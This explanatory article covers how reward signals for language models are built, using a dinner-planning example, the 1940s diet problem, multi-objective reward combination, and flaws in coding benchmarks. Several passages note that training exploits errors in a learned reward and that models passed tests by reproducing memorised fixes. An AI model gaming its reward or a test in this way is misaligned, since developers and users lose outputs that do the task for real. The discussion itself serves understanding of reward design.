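# How style, long-term benefit and personal taste are turned into reward signals for AI systems

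## Rewards, checkable tasks and the qualities they leave out

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving its outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers of language models use it after a longer first phase in which the model learns to predict text. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running code against its tests or comparing an answer with the known one. No such program exists for much of what people want from an assistant, including style, long-term benefit to the user and personal taste, so developers have to get the reward some other way.

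### How a reward changes a model

A dinner-planning assistant might take a list of what is in the user's cupboard and reply with a recipe. The language model behind it builds the reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving every possible reply some probability. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule for how likely each action is in each situation. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) defines the situation as the request plus the text so far, and the action as the next token.

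In each round of training, the model writes several recipes for the same cupboard of ingredients, something scores each one, and an update makes the better-scored recipes more likely and the others less likely. The next round uses another cupboard. A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then uses these values to adjust the model's probabilities, limiting how much a change in probability can count in a single update.

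In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a reasoning model this way, with 16 outputs for each question. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, each counts for zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that such a group contributes nothing to the update, even if every answer in it was wrong. The same holds when every answer is right. Once all 16 recipes can be cooked with what is in the cupboard, a reward for that alone provides no further training signal, however much the recipes differ in other ways.

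Many versions also charge the model for moving away from where it started. The quantity that training tries to make as large as possible is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this phase. The first term is the average reward over the replies the policy gives. The second is a penalty for drift. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average, over those same replies, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each one has become. A recipe that the trained model gives ten times as often as the starting model did contributes about 2.3 to that average. The number β sets the price of a unit of drift.

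The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a learned reward contains errors that the policy may exploit. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the worst case as gibberish that happens to score well. Developers vary in how much they rely on the penalty. DeepSeek set β at 0.001, so the tenfold change subtracts 0.0023 from the reward, while a right answer adds 1. It also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, drops the penalty and calls this common practice.

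The objective has an exact solution, and it bears on everything a reward leaves out. As *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) sets out, the best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(R(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

Two replies with the same reward therefore keep their original probability ratio, so in theory training on correctness doesn't change the style of correct replies. If the starting model wrote a rambling but cookable recipe three times as often as a terse, cookable one, a reward for cookability leaves the ratio at three to one.

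In practice it often doesn't. The same paper cites experiments in which models trained on checkable rewards began to give less varied outputs. Before R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding only right answers and adherence to a simple format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its text was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the text more readable and closer to what people prefer.

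### Where the number comes from

A verifiable reward is a reward computed by a fixed check. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The recipe keeps the existing objective but replaces the learned scorer with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this works: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner.

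"Verifiable" and "correct" mean different things. A rule can give partial credit or deduct points for length or slowness, as *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) notes, so some aspects of how a task is done are verifiable too. An output can also pass a check without being correct, for instance when the tests for a piece of code are weak. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that operate ordinary software through its screens, notes that such rewards are easier to audit than people's stated preferences, but that nobody should assume they are complete or impossible to game.

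When no check exists for a task, developers use a model to score the outputs. A reward model is trained on human or AI judgements to predict how good an output is. DeepSeek trained one for general helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of replies, after another language model had picked the better reply in each pair. A judge model is a language model that developers simply prompt to grade outputs, often against a weighted list of criteria called a rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this as turning a fuzzy preference into a single number.

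*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares different sources of reward. Reward models cover a wide range of requests, but their criteria are implicit in the comparisons they learned from. Verifiable rewards are explicit and reliable but unavailable for most open-ended requests. A judge model without a rubric can grade anything, but nobody can inspect its criteria. Developers combine these sources. *Olmo 3*, for example, trains on both verifiable and judge-model rewards across mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat.

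### Doing the task and doing it well

Software engineers named this division long before language models. Functional requirements cover what a system must do, and non-functional requirements cover how well, or in what manner, it must do it. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), international standard 25010, divides product quality into nine characteristics. One of these, functional suitability, is about providing functions that meet users' "stated and implied needs"; others include performance efficiency and safety.

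Glinz observes in *On Non-Functional Requirements* that engineers agree on measuring performance in time, volume, or volume per unit of time, but have no agreed measure for any other quality. The people involved must first decide how to measure it. Anyone designing a reward for plain writing must likewise first decide how to measure plainness.

The line between functional and non-functional requirements is also less sharp than the names suggest. Glinz gives the example of a database requirement, "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access", which is non-functional by all the usual definitions. If it is rewritten to say that the database opens only to users with an authorised name and password, it becomes functional, although the need behind it is the same. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, collected the requirements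 that 11 industrial specifications had filed under "non-functional" or a named quality. After splitting the compound ones, they had 530, and 75% of these described the behaviour of the system. They conclude that engineers could handle many of them just like functional requirements. According to *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020), academics now largely agree that the term "non-functional requirement" is best avoided. That paper uses "quality requirement" for properties of the product. The older term is still useful for describing what a check of the task leaves out.

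In requests to an assistant, the same quality can be a matter of style or part of the task, depending on whether the user has said exactly how much of it they want. Brevity is normally a matter of style, but if the user asks for a recipe in 50 words, it is part of the task, and a program can count the words. Weng and colleagues built a training method around this distinction. They extract the explicit constraints from each prompt, such as length limits, counts, and required or forbidden strings, and compile them into small checking programs. They use a language model to assess whatever calls for an overall judgement.

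### Sorting the demands on a dinner planner

Say the cupboard holds rice, eggs, cabbage, vinegar and a jar of bottled sauce. A good reply has to meet at least four demands.

Task success means that the user can cook the recipe with what is in the cupboard. A program can check much of this by comparing the ingredient list with the cupboard's contents, but that check would still pass a recipe that boils the rice for only two minutes.

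The steps should be short and plain, which is a matter of style, but even here the engineers' distinction between function and style is not clear-cut. ISO/IEC counts leaving out unnecessary steps as part of functional suitability, so including a pointless step is a functional fault, even though describing a necessary step in too many words is a fault of style.

The food should do the eater good over months. This is a nutrition-like quality, meaning a benefit or harm that arrives after the user has given feedback and that the user cannot judge when giving it. Similarly, a homework helper that hands over answers may please a pupil today but leave them worse off at the exam. A score for a single recipe can also miss harm that builds up over many meals, because one salty dinner hardly matters but two hundred do.

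Last, this eater likes sour food. That is personal taste, on which people differ without anyone being mistaken.

Two questions separate these qualities. Do well-informed people still disagree about it? And can the user judge it at once, when giving feedback?

| Demand | Do well-informed people still disagree? | Can the user judge at once? |
|---|---|---|
| Short, plain steps (style) | Mostly not | Yes |
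| Good for the eater over months (nutrition-like) | Mostly not | No |
| Sour enough for this eater (taste) | Yes | Yes, on eating it |

The answers tell a developer whose judgement could serve as the reward. Almost any careful reader can judge whether steps are plain, so the developer can pool many readers' verdicts. A user's thumbs-up, even a sincere one, is poor evidence of a diet's effect, so the developer needs an expert or a later measurement. Verdicts on sourness shouldn't be pooled, because averaging the ratings of people who love vinegar with those of people who can't stand it gives a score that suits neither group.

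The word "well-informed" matters in the first question. Nutrition scientists disagree about evidence, and better evidence could settle their disputes, but no study will show that a person who dislikes vinegar is wrong. Style doesn't fit neatly in its row of the table. Most readers dislike padding, but some like a chatty recipe and others want three bare lines, and that difference is a matter of taste. The table also leaves out cases where people differ and the user can't yet judge, such as whether a particular eater would come to love bitter greens after a dozen dinners. Other people can't make that judgment for the eater, who doesn't yet have the experience to make it.

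A peanut allergy is harder to classify. It resembles taste because it varies from person to person, and nutrition because it concerns health. But the variation is in people's bodies. Nobody who knows about the allergy thinks a peanut dish is a fine choice for the person who has it, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is also no if the peanut is in a bottled sauce and the eater is only reading the recipe. Those answers would group the allergy with long-term nutrition, except that the developer doesn't need to wait for the outcome. Given a list of forbidden ingredients and the contents of the sauce, a program can check the recipe before anyone cooks it. The requirement "safe for this eater" has been restated as "contains nothing on this list", as in Glinz's database example.

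A known allergy belongs with task success, as a condition to meet before any other score counts. Adding it to the other scores as one more term would be dangerous, because a recipe with peanuts could make up the lost points by being charming and well written. An allergy the user hasn't mentioned is harder to score. It is surely among the "implied needs" of the ISO/IEC definition, but there is no list to check against, and about the best a developer can do is reward the assistant for asking about allergies.

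Suppose the user asks the assistant to end the recipe with a joke about cabbage. Being funny is now part of the task, as brevity was for the user who wanted 50 words, but no program can check it. A functional requirement can therefore be as hard to score as the manner of a response. By the two questions, a joke is close to a matter of taste, because the user knows at once whether it was funny and well-informed people go on disagreeing. Srivastava and Aggarwal name humour, along with helpfulness, as a quality that is hard to define with a labelled dataset but that rewards built on human preferences can capture. The developer still has to decide whose preferences to use. A pool of raters could weed out the jokes that nobody finds funny, such as those with a pun that doesn't work or a missing punchline. For the rest, the developer would have to know what the particular user finds funny.

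## Writing a quality down by hand: the diet problem

The most direct way to reward a quality is to write a formula for it by hand. Economists and mathematicians tried this with diets in the 1940s. Their formulas produced lists of foods to buy, so the mistakes are unusually easy to see.

### The cheapest adequate diet

The diet problem asks for the cheapest set of foods that meets a person's nutritional needs. Let $x_i$ be the number of servings of food $i$, $c_i$ its cost per serving, $a_{ij}$ the amount of nutrient $j$ in a serving, and $N_j$ the least of that nutrient a person needs. The problem is then

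$$\min_x \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i a_{ij}x_i \ge N_j \ \text{for every nutrient } j, \qquad x_i \ge 0$$

This is a linear programme. Doubling the amount of a food doubles its cost and its nutrients, and nothing else about the food counts.

The NEOS Guide, an online reference on optimisation, works through a small example with corn, milk and bread. It allows at most 10 servings of each and requires at least 2,000 calories and 5,000 units of vitamin A. The cheapest diet is 10 servings of milk, 10 of bread and 1.94 of corn, for $3.15. Solving the programme also shows how much loosening each limit would save. Requiring one calorie less would save a quarter of a cent, while requiring slightly less vitamin A would save nothing, because this diet already has more than the minimum.

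In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an answer to a full-sized diet problem with nine nutritional requirements and 77 foods. He knew of no method for finding the exact minimum, so he narrowed the list by hand and arrived at a diet costing $39.93 a year in 1939 prices. By 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig had invented a method that could find the minimum, the simplex algorithm, and Stigler's data became its first large test. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days on the calculation. They found a true minimum of $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's answer.

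Stigler's diet had five foods: wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. *The "Stigler Gap"* (Locks, 1980) reprints the quantities, which include 370 pounds of flour and 285 pounds of beans for one person for a year. The diet is monotonous because, if the only limits are nine nutrient minimums, there is always a cheapest diet with nine foods or fewer, however many foods are on sale.

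Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes Stigler's remark about his minimum-cost diets that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". Professional dieticians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much, which Stigler attributed to palatability, variety and the prestige of certain foods. He thought it useful to separate the cost of nutrition from the cost of these other qualities.

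### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. He was then working at the RAND Corporation, which had an IBM 701 computer, and he decided to use it to plan his meals. Cost no longer mattered. He wanted to eat under 1,500 calories a day without feeling hungry, so he needed a formula for fullness. He chose the weight of a food minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods and promised to follow whatever diet the computer produced. A colleague, Ray Fulkerson, objected that people solve such models for others to follow, not for themselves.

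The first menu was a bit odd but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so his formula counted all of it as filling. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food. One wrong entry among 500 foods had been enough to ruin the menu. A person picking foods at random would rarely have chosen vinegar, but an optimiser selects the highest-scoring foods, and an error in a food's favour is one way to score high.

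The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. He phoned his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The data were fine, but the model lacked a limit on salt, which nobody had written down because people keep to it without being told. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. He says this is how upper bounds on variables first entered linear programming.

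The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig's wife Anne, who did the cooking, doubted he would make it to the hospital and limited him to a couple of cupfuls. With bran capped, the following menu was almost the same but had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. Dantzig attributed this to the two foods' similar nutritional contents. Capping one food makes the optimiser switch to the nearest substitute, so a person who repairs a formula one item at a time may have to make many repairs. The swap also casts doubt on the formula, since two pounds of syrup would surely not feel as filling as two pounds of bran.

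Anne then took over. She had seen some good ideas in the menus, and she put her husband on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

A dinner-planning assistant trained to maximise dry weight per recipe would probably go wrong more slowly. It would start from ordinary recipes, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model would discourage it from suggesting 500 gallons of vinegar. But the reward would still favour such suggestions, and no cook would read every menu.

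### Writing palatability in as limits

Later researchers still minimized cost, as Stigler had, but added rules to make the food bearable. Locks reports that Victor Smith, in a 1963 book, took some of these rules from a survey of what families bought. One of his models required minimum amounts of 41 foods that at least 90% of the families had eaten. The diet grew from 6 foods to 62, and its daily cost per person rose from 33.6 cents to 52.3.

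Locks used 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, at January 1976 prices. Dieticians give each food a "separation rating", the minimum number of meals that should pass between two servings. A rating of 8 allows one serving every nine meals, or 10 a month. Locks turned these ratings into caps on servings and added 12 further rules, including at least 60 servings of meat, poultry or fish a month, no more than four candy bars, and a serving of tartar sauce with every serving of fish.

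With only the nutrient limits and a cap of 90 servings a month on each food (one per meal), the model's diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55 a month. It included both white and brown sugar at every meal. With the palatability rules, the diet had 68 foods and cost $34.51. Locks, using Smith's term, calls the difference of about 63 cents a day the Stigler gap. It measures how much the palatability rules add to the cost, not how much anyone would enjoy the food.

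The richer diet also stays very close to its limits, with 56 of its 68 foods at their caps. Locks required at least 30 servings of fresh fruit or juice, and the diet contains exactly 30, made up of 22 servings of juice and 8 bananas. If more of a quality costs money, the optimiser provides only as much as the written limit requires.

Locks calls the limits and separation ratings "somewhat arbitrary" and warns against taking the result as the best diet. *A Review of the Use of Linear Programming to Optimize Diets* (van Dooren, 2018) looked at 52 later studies and found that none had settled how to calculate whether people would accept a diet.

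Some researchers stopped using least cost as the objective. *Linear programming techniques for the construction of palatable human diets* (1994) explains that minimizing cost leads to food that is unpalatable, both in general and to particular people. One alternative, described by van Dooren, starts from a person's current diet and looks for the smallest changes that meet the nutritional targets. The penalty for drift in reinforcement learning similarly treats the starting point as a rough guide to everything the formula leaves out. For food, this assumes that people's current diets reflect what they like, and not just what they are used to or can afford.

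### Four ways to combine a quality with task success

The diet problem minimises one aim and puts limits on the rest, which is one of at least four ways to combine aims. Below, $T$ is an output's score on the task, $Q$ is its score on some quality, $w$ is a weight and $t$ is a threshold.

| Form | Rule | What it assumes about trade-offs | What a person must set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise $T + wQ$ | Enough quality makes up for any failure at the task, at a fixed rate | The rate $w$ |
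| Hard limit | Maximise $Q$ among outputs with $T \ge t$ | Nothing makes up for missing the limit, and exceeding it earns nothing | The limit $t$ |
| Gate | Maximise $T + wQ$ if $T \ge t$, and $T$ alone otherwise | Quality is worthless until the task is done, and then trades at a fixed rate | Both $t$ and $w$ |
| Strict priority | Maximise $T$, and use $Q$ only to break ties | No gain in quality is worth any loss on the task | The order, and what counts as a tie |

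The choice can matter more than the numbers. Suppose the dinner planner has three candidate dishes, each scored from 0 to 1 as (health, taste). Boiled cabbage scores (1, 0), rice soaked in bottled sauce scores (0, 1), and egg-fried rice with cabbage scores (0.45, 0.45). Most people would probably want the fried rice.

A weighted sum of these scores never selects the fried rice. With weight $w$ on health and $1-w$ on taste, the cabbage scores $w$, the soaked rice scores $1-w$, and the fried rice always scores 0.45. Since either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, the cabbage or the soaked rice always scores higher than the fried rice. However, requiring a score of at least 0.4 on both health and taste rules out everything except the fried rice.

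This is a general weakness of weighted sums. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option beats it on one score without doing worse on another, and all three dinners are on it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes that weighted sums miss the points where the front bends inwards, as it does at the fried rice. Trying more weights doesn't help. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), an algorithm with 11 different weightings still failed to cover the front.

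One remedy, Chebyshev scalarisation, picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal is smallest. If the ideal is (1, 1) and the weights are equal, the cabbage and the soaked rice each fall short by 1 on one score, while the fried rice's largest shortfall is 0.55, so it wins. In the same 2025 experiments, this method recovered some of the missing solutions but not all.

A gate can also favour the fried rice. If the task is "healthy enough", with $T = 1$ for a health score of at least 0.4 and $T = 0$ otherwise, and $Q$ is taste, then the cabbage scores 1, the soaked rice 0, and the fried rice $1 + 0.45w$, so the fried rice wins at any positive weight. The threshold is partly responsible for this result, because even without a gate, adding $wQ$ to the pass-or-fail score selects the fried rice as long as $w$ is below about 1.8. Above that, the soaked rice wins on taste alone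 unless a gate prevents it.

Strict priority for health selects the cabbage, which scores 1 on health against 0.45 for the fried rice. Taste would matter only if dinners tied on health. Exact ties are rare when scores can take any value, so a tiny gain in health would outrank any improvement in taste. If every dinner above 0.4 on health counts as tied, taste decides between the cabbage and the fried rice, and the fried rice wins. *SPA* (2025) applies strict priority to language models, ranking an aim such as harmlessness above helpfulness, and notes that doing so exactly can be infeasible for such models.

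### Limits on the average and limits on each output

A policy can give different answers to the same request, so a limit could apply to every answer or only to the average. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses policies that choose at random among simpler ones. If the planner flips a coin each evening between boiled cabbage and soaked rice, its average score is (0.5, 0.5). That average meets a floor of 0.4 on both scores and beats the fried rice on both, but every dinner fails one of the floors.

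Training methods often use the average. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a person sets the thresholds and training adjusts the weight of a penalty for each one, so the developer doesn't have to guess the weights. But suppose the planner maximises average health while keeping average taste at 0.4 or higher. The best policy serves cabbage on 60% of evenings and soaked rice on 40%, and never serves the fried rice.

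In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this problem "safety compensation". They score harm as a cost, and any answer that scores above zero is unsafe. Two answers with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, so they pass even though one is unsafe. In one of their experiments, a model's average was within the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and training on the average didn't help. Their remedy counts only costs above zero, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. The number of unsafe answers then fell.

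Which version is right depends on who bears the result. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of choosing a medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own outcome and not the average. In the diet problem, the eater presumably wants every dinner to taste good enough to eat, but for salt or calories the weekly average may be what matters.

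### Weights, gates and priorities in training

A further difficulty is that a model learns some rewards faster than others during training. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Brevity was easier to learn. In a small model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell. In a larger one, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong answers. On AIME, the mathematics competition, that share clearly rose only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

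Liu and colleagues then added a gate, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. These are the larger model's results on AIME, using their own training method:

| | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length rewarded regardless | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without the gate, the model's answers became shorter but somewhat less accurate. With it, they became both shorter and more accurate than at the start, although more of them ran over the limit.

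The method, also called GDPO, rescales each reward separately within a group of outputs before adding them. GRPO adds each output's rewards first and then rescales the total, so with two outputs, totals of 0 and 1 give the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2. GDPO preserves that difference, but it can also magnify a minor reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that four attempts at variants of GDPO failed to beat a simpler gated reward, and attributes this to dilution of the correctness signal. One attempt was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence about the method itself, but the paper's lesson was also to gate secondary rewards behind correctness.

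*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) compared several ways of combining rewards for correct answers, good reasoning and conciseness on one language model of about 30 billion parameters. With GDPO and equal weights, the average answer shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Weighting correctness 25 times as heavily brought accuracy back to 70.0%. The developers had to find this weight by trial, after also testing 1 and 5.

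They then tried a gate and a form of strict priority. For strict priority, they trained a separate specialist model for each group of aims and checked each answer against the aims in order. The specialist for the first aim the answer failed then corrected it. This reached 74.5% accuracy and the gated reward reached about 73.4%, which are hard to tell apart given the error margins. Both methods made answers more concise, by a little under half as much as a specialist in conciseness did.

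Strict priority still protected correctness when there were five ranked aims instead of three, but the third and fourth aims, thorough checking and efficient reasoning, ended slightly below where they had started. Answers that keep failing an early check earn no reward for the later ones.

Robotics offers a scheme between a gate and strict priority. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, sort requirements into safety, target and comfort. For a car on a track, safety means never hitting a wall, the target is to finish a lap, and comfort covers matters such as smooth steering. With one requirement of each kind, scored $S$, $G$ and $C$, the situation at any moment is worth

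$$\Psi = S + S\,G + S\,G\,C$$

Safety is either 0 or 1, and the other two can take any value from 0 to 1. A car clear of the walls, halfway round and with a comfort score of 0.8 gets 1 + 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 1.9. Because comfort is multiplied by progress, it counts for more as the car gets closer to finishing, without anyone choosing a weight for it. If the car hits a wall, the whole reward drops to zero.

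At each step the car receives the change in $\Psi$ as a reward, on top of a basic reward for reaching the target. Berducci and colleagues show that a policy that is best under this combined reward is also best under the basic reward alone. So in theory comfort only guides the learning, and a jerky lap is as good as a smooth one if both reach the target. In practice, cars trained with the comfort terms gave smooth commands 70% of the time, against 32% without them. But they stayed above the minimum speed only 48% of the time, down from 89%, because the scheme ranks comfort below the target and does not rank the comfort requirements against each other.

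How the ranked scheme compared with weighted sums depended on the task. For a two-legged robot on rough ground, the ranked scheme met the safety and target requirements in 85% of trials, compared with 3% for each of two weightings. On the simpler driving task, the ranked scheme met them in 73% of trials, and the two weightings in 69% and 75%.

Someone still has to decide which steering angle counts as comfortable. In the dinner planner, a dietician could set the minimum score for health, but the eater has to set the minimum for taste, and both need to know which dinners they can make from what's in the cupboard. If they require 0.5 on each instead of 0.4, no dinner qualifies.

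## Why correctness is easier to reward than quality

The diet formulas and the comfort score for the driving car depended on somebody deciding what counted as filling, bearable or smooth. A reward for a right answer seems to need much less of that. The argument that the two kinds of reward really differ has five premises:

1. A correctness check gives the same verdict whoever runs it.
2. For most other qualities, the only instrument is someone's judgement.
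3. People's judgements differ for reasons other than error.
4. Quality depends on the absence of defects that nobody has listed.
5. Training finds the gaps between a measure and the aim behind it.

If all five claims hold, a reward for quality is harder to state than a reward for correctness, and less safe to train against. Most of the claims need some revision first.

### The same verdict every time

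Even mechanical checks can misjudge correctness. SWE-bench is a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models, in which a model repairs a fault in real open-source software and a suite of tests checks whether the repair works. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* lists several problems with the original version. Some tests were so specific that they could reject correct repairs. Some task descriptions allowed several readings while the tests accepted only one. Some tests could pass or fail depending on the operating system or Python version, so two people checking the same repair could get different results.

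In 2024 OpenAI had three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and kept 500 under the name SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of these, which its model o3 did not reliably solve. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is 'contaminated' by broken tests* (2026), 59.4% of the audited problems had flaws. In 35.5% the tests relied on function names that the prompt didn't mention, and in 18.8% they checked for unrelated features. About 82 problems were therefore flawed, a sixth of the benchmark, not counting any among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit.

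A test that requires a name the task doesn't state will consistently fail correct fixes that use a different name. A pass is also unlikely to reflect skill alone, because the model has to guess the name or remember it. The audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini reproduced human-written fixes exactly, which suggests that the answers were in their training data.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which models that had scored about 70% on Verified scored only about 23%. Pro's tasks are also longer, so memorization probably explains only part of the drop. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro for flaws as well.

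So the first premise is true if everyone runs the check on the same setup, but it means only that the verdicts will be consistent, not that they will be correct. Consistency is still useful because once an auditor finds the line of a test that requires the unstated name, deleting it corrects the verdict on every later output. There is no similar way to correct a reader's feeling that a recipe is dull.

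### Judgement as the instrument

Those tests also relied on human judgement, since engineers wrote them and three experts reviewed each problem. But they only had to do this once per problem, and a program could then run the tests on any number of repairs. For most qualities, a person has to judge each new output, or a developer has to train a model to imitate those judgements.

Running time, word count and salt are difficult cases for the second premise because a program can measure each of them exactly. They differ in whether someone who knew the number would still want to look at the output. A user who knows the running time on a given machine with given inputs usually wouldn't, because the seconds are what the user cares about. Someone who knows a recipe's word count would still want to read it, because a 50-word recipe can waste more words than a 300-word one. A dietician who knew the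 total salt in a dinner would also still want to see the rest of the dinner.

The premise should therefore be limited to qualities for which any number is only a proxy. These qualities still matter in much of what people use language models for. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use is open-ended writing, such as advice, explanations and fiction.

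Having only judgement to go on may be less of a handicap than it sounds, because judging can be easier than producing. Plenty of people who can't cook know a good soup. Motwani and colleagues make this precise for a language model. Let $G$ be the average quality of a single output, and $V_N$ the average quality of the output that the model itself picks as the best of $N$ attempts. The model has a generation-verification gap if, for some $N$,

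$$V_N - G > 0$$

If a judge's picks are better on average than random ones, that doesn't mean the judge is good, because any judge who does better than a coin toss will achieve this. Suppose a dinner planner writes two recipes with qualities 0.6 and 0.4. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 0.5, while a judge who picks the better recipe only 60% of the time gets 0.52.

Motwani and colleagues tested whether models are better at judging short stories than at writing them. Two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, each wrote several stories and compared them in pairs. The stories they picked beat single attempts even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the larger model. GPT-5.2 decided which stories were better, so this result shows only that the small models agree with a stronger one more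 often than chance. But the researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on pairwise verdicts from a frozen copy of itself, and human readers then preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. A model's judgements can evidently work as a reward even when nobody can specify what makes a story good.

### Why judges disagree

Careful judges can still disagree about quality, so averaging many verdicts does not necessarily measure it. Expert reviewing gives some idea of how large the disagreement can be. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* About half the variation in review scores was subjective. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half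 of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review.

Those last two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree about a quarter of all papers. The papers that only the first committee accepts are then an eighth of the total, which is half of what it accepts, and the same holds for the second. Two committees choosing at random, at the same acceptance rate, would disagree about 37.5% of the papers. The reviewers did better than that, though perhaps by less than authors would hope.

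Reviewers with more relevant expertise might agree more often. Conferences match reviewers to papers automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues note that many reviewers are inexperienced or work on other topics. Some of the disagreement may therefore be error, but the experiment can't show how much.

Asking the same person twice would help to separate noise from differences in taste. If a taster calls the cabbage too sour on Monday and fine on Tuesday, that is noise, and averaging will reduce it. If two tasters each repeat their own verdict and still differ, their tastes differ, and rating more carefully won't make them agree. A developer could train raters with a style guide until they agree about tone, but they might only be applying the guide rather than reporting their own preferences.

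The premise looks safe for taste and for part of style, but it fails for healthiness, where the disputes are about facts.

### Defects nobody listed

Sorting a list has a complete definition of success, which is that the output contains the same items in order. Any output that meets this definition is correct. Nobody has a definition like that for a good recipe. A good recipe has to meet conditions such as "not too salty" and "no longer than a page", but a recipe can meet a hundred of these and still be bad. For example, George Dantzig's program for planning his meals produced a diet with 200 bouillon cubes a day, which met every condition he had written down.

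The correctness of most software is harder to check than that of a sorting function. SWE-bench Pro requires a model to add a feature without breaking existing ones, but its tests can only catch breakage that somebody thought to test for. Code that passes may also be so badly written that a maintainer wouldn't want it. A formal proof comes closest to a complete check, but a person still has to state the theorem they meant. Checks of correctness are incomplete, but measures of quality usually leave out more.

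The fourth premise is also limited in what it can prove, because people can notice a defect without a list. Dantzig needed only one mouthful of broth. The expert reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study scored papers under broad headings such as clarity and originality, but their comments identified unprincipled choices of data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that it was hard to tell what mattered. Unlisted defects are mainly a problem for formulas and rubrics. A judge who sees the whole output can catch many of them, but not those that only show later, such as the effect of a year of salty dinners.

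### What training does with errors

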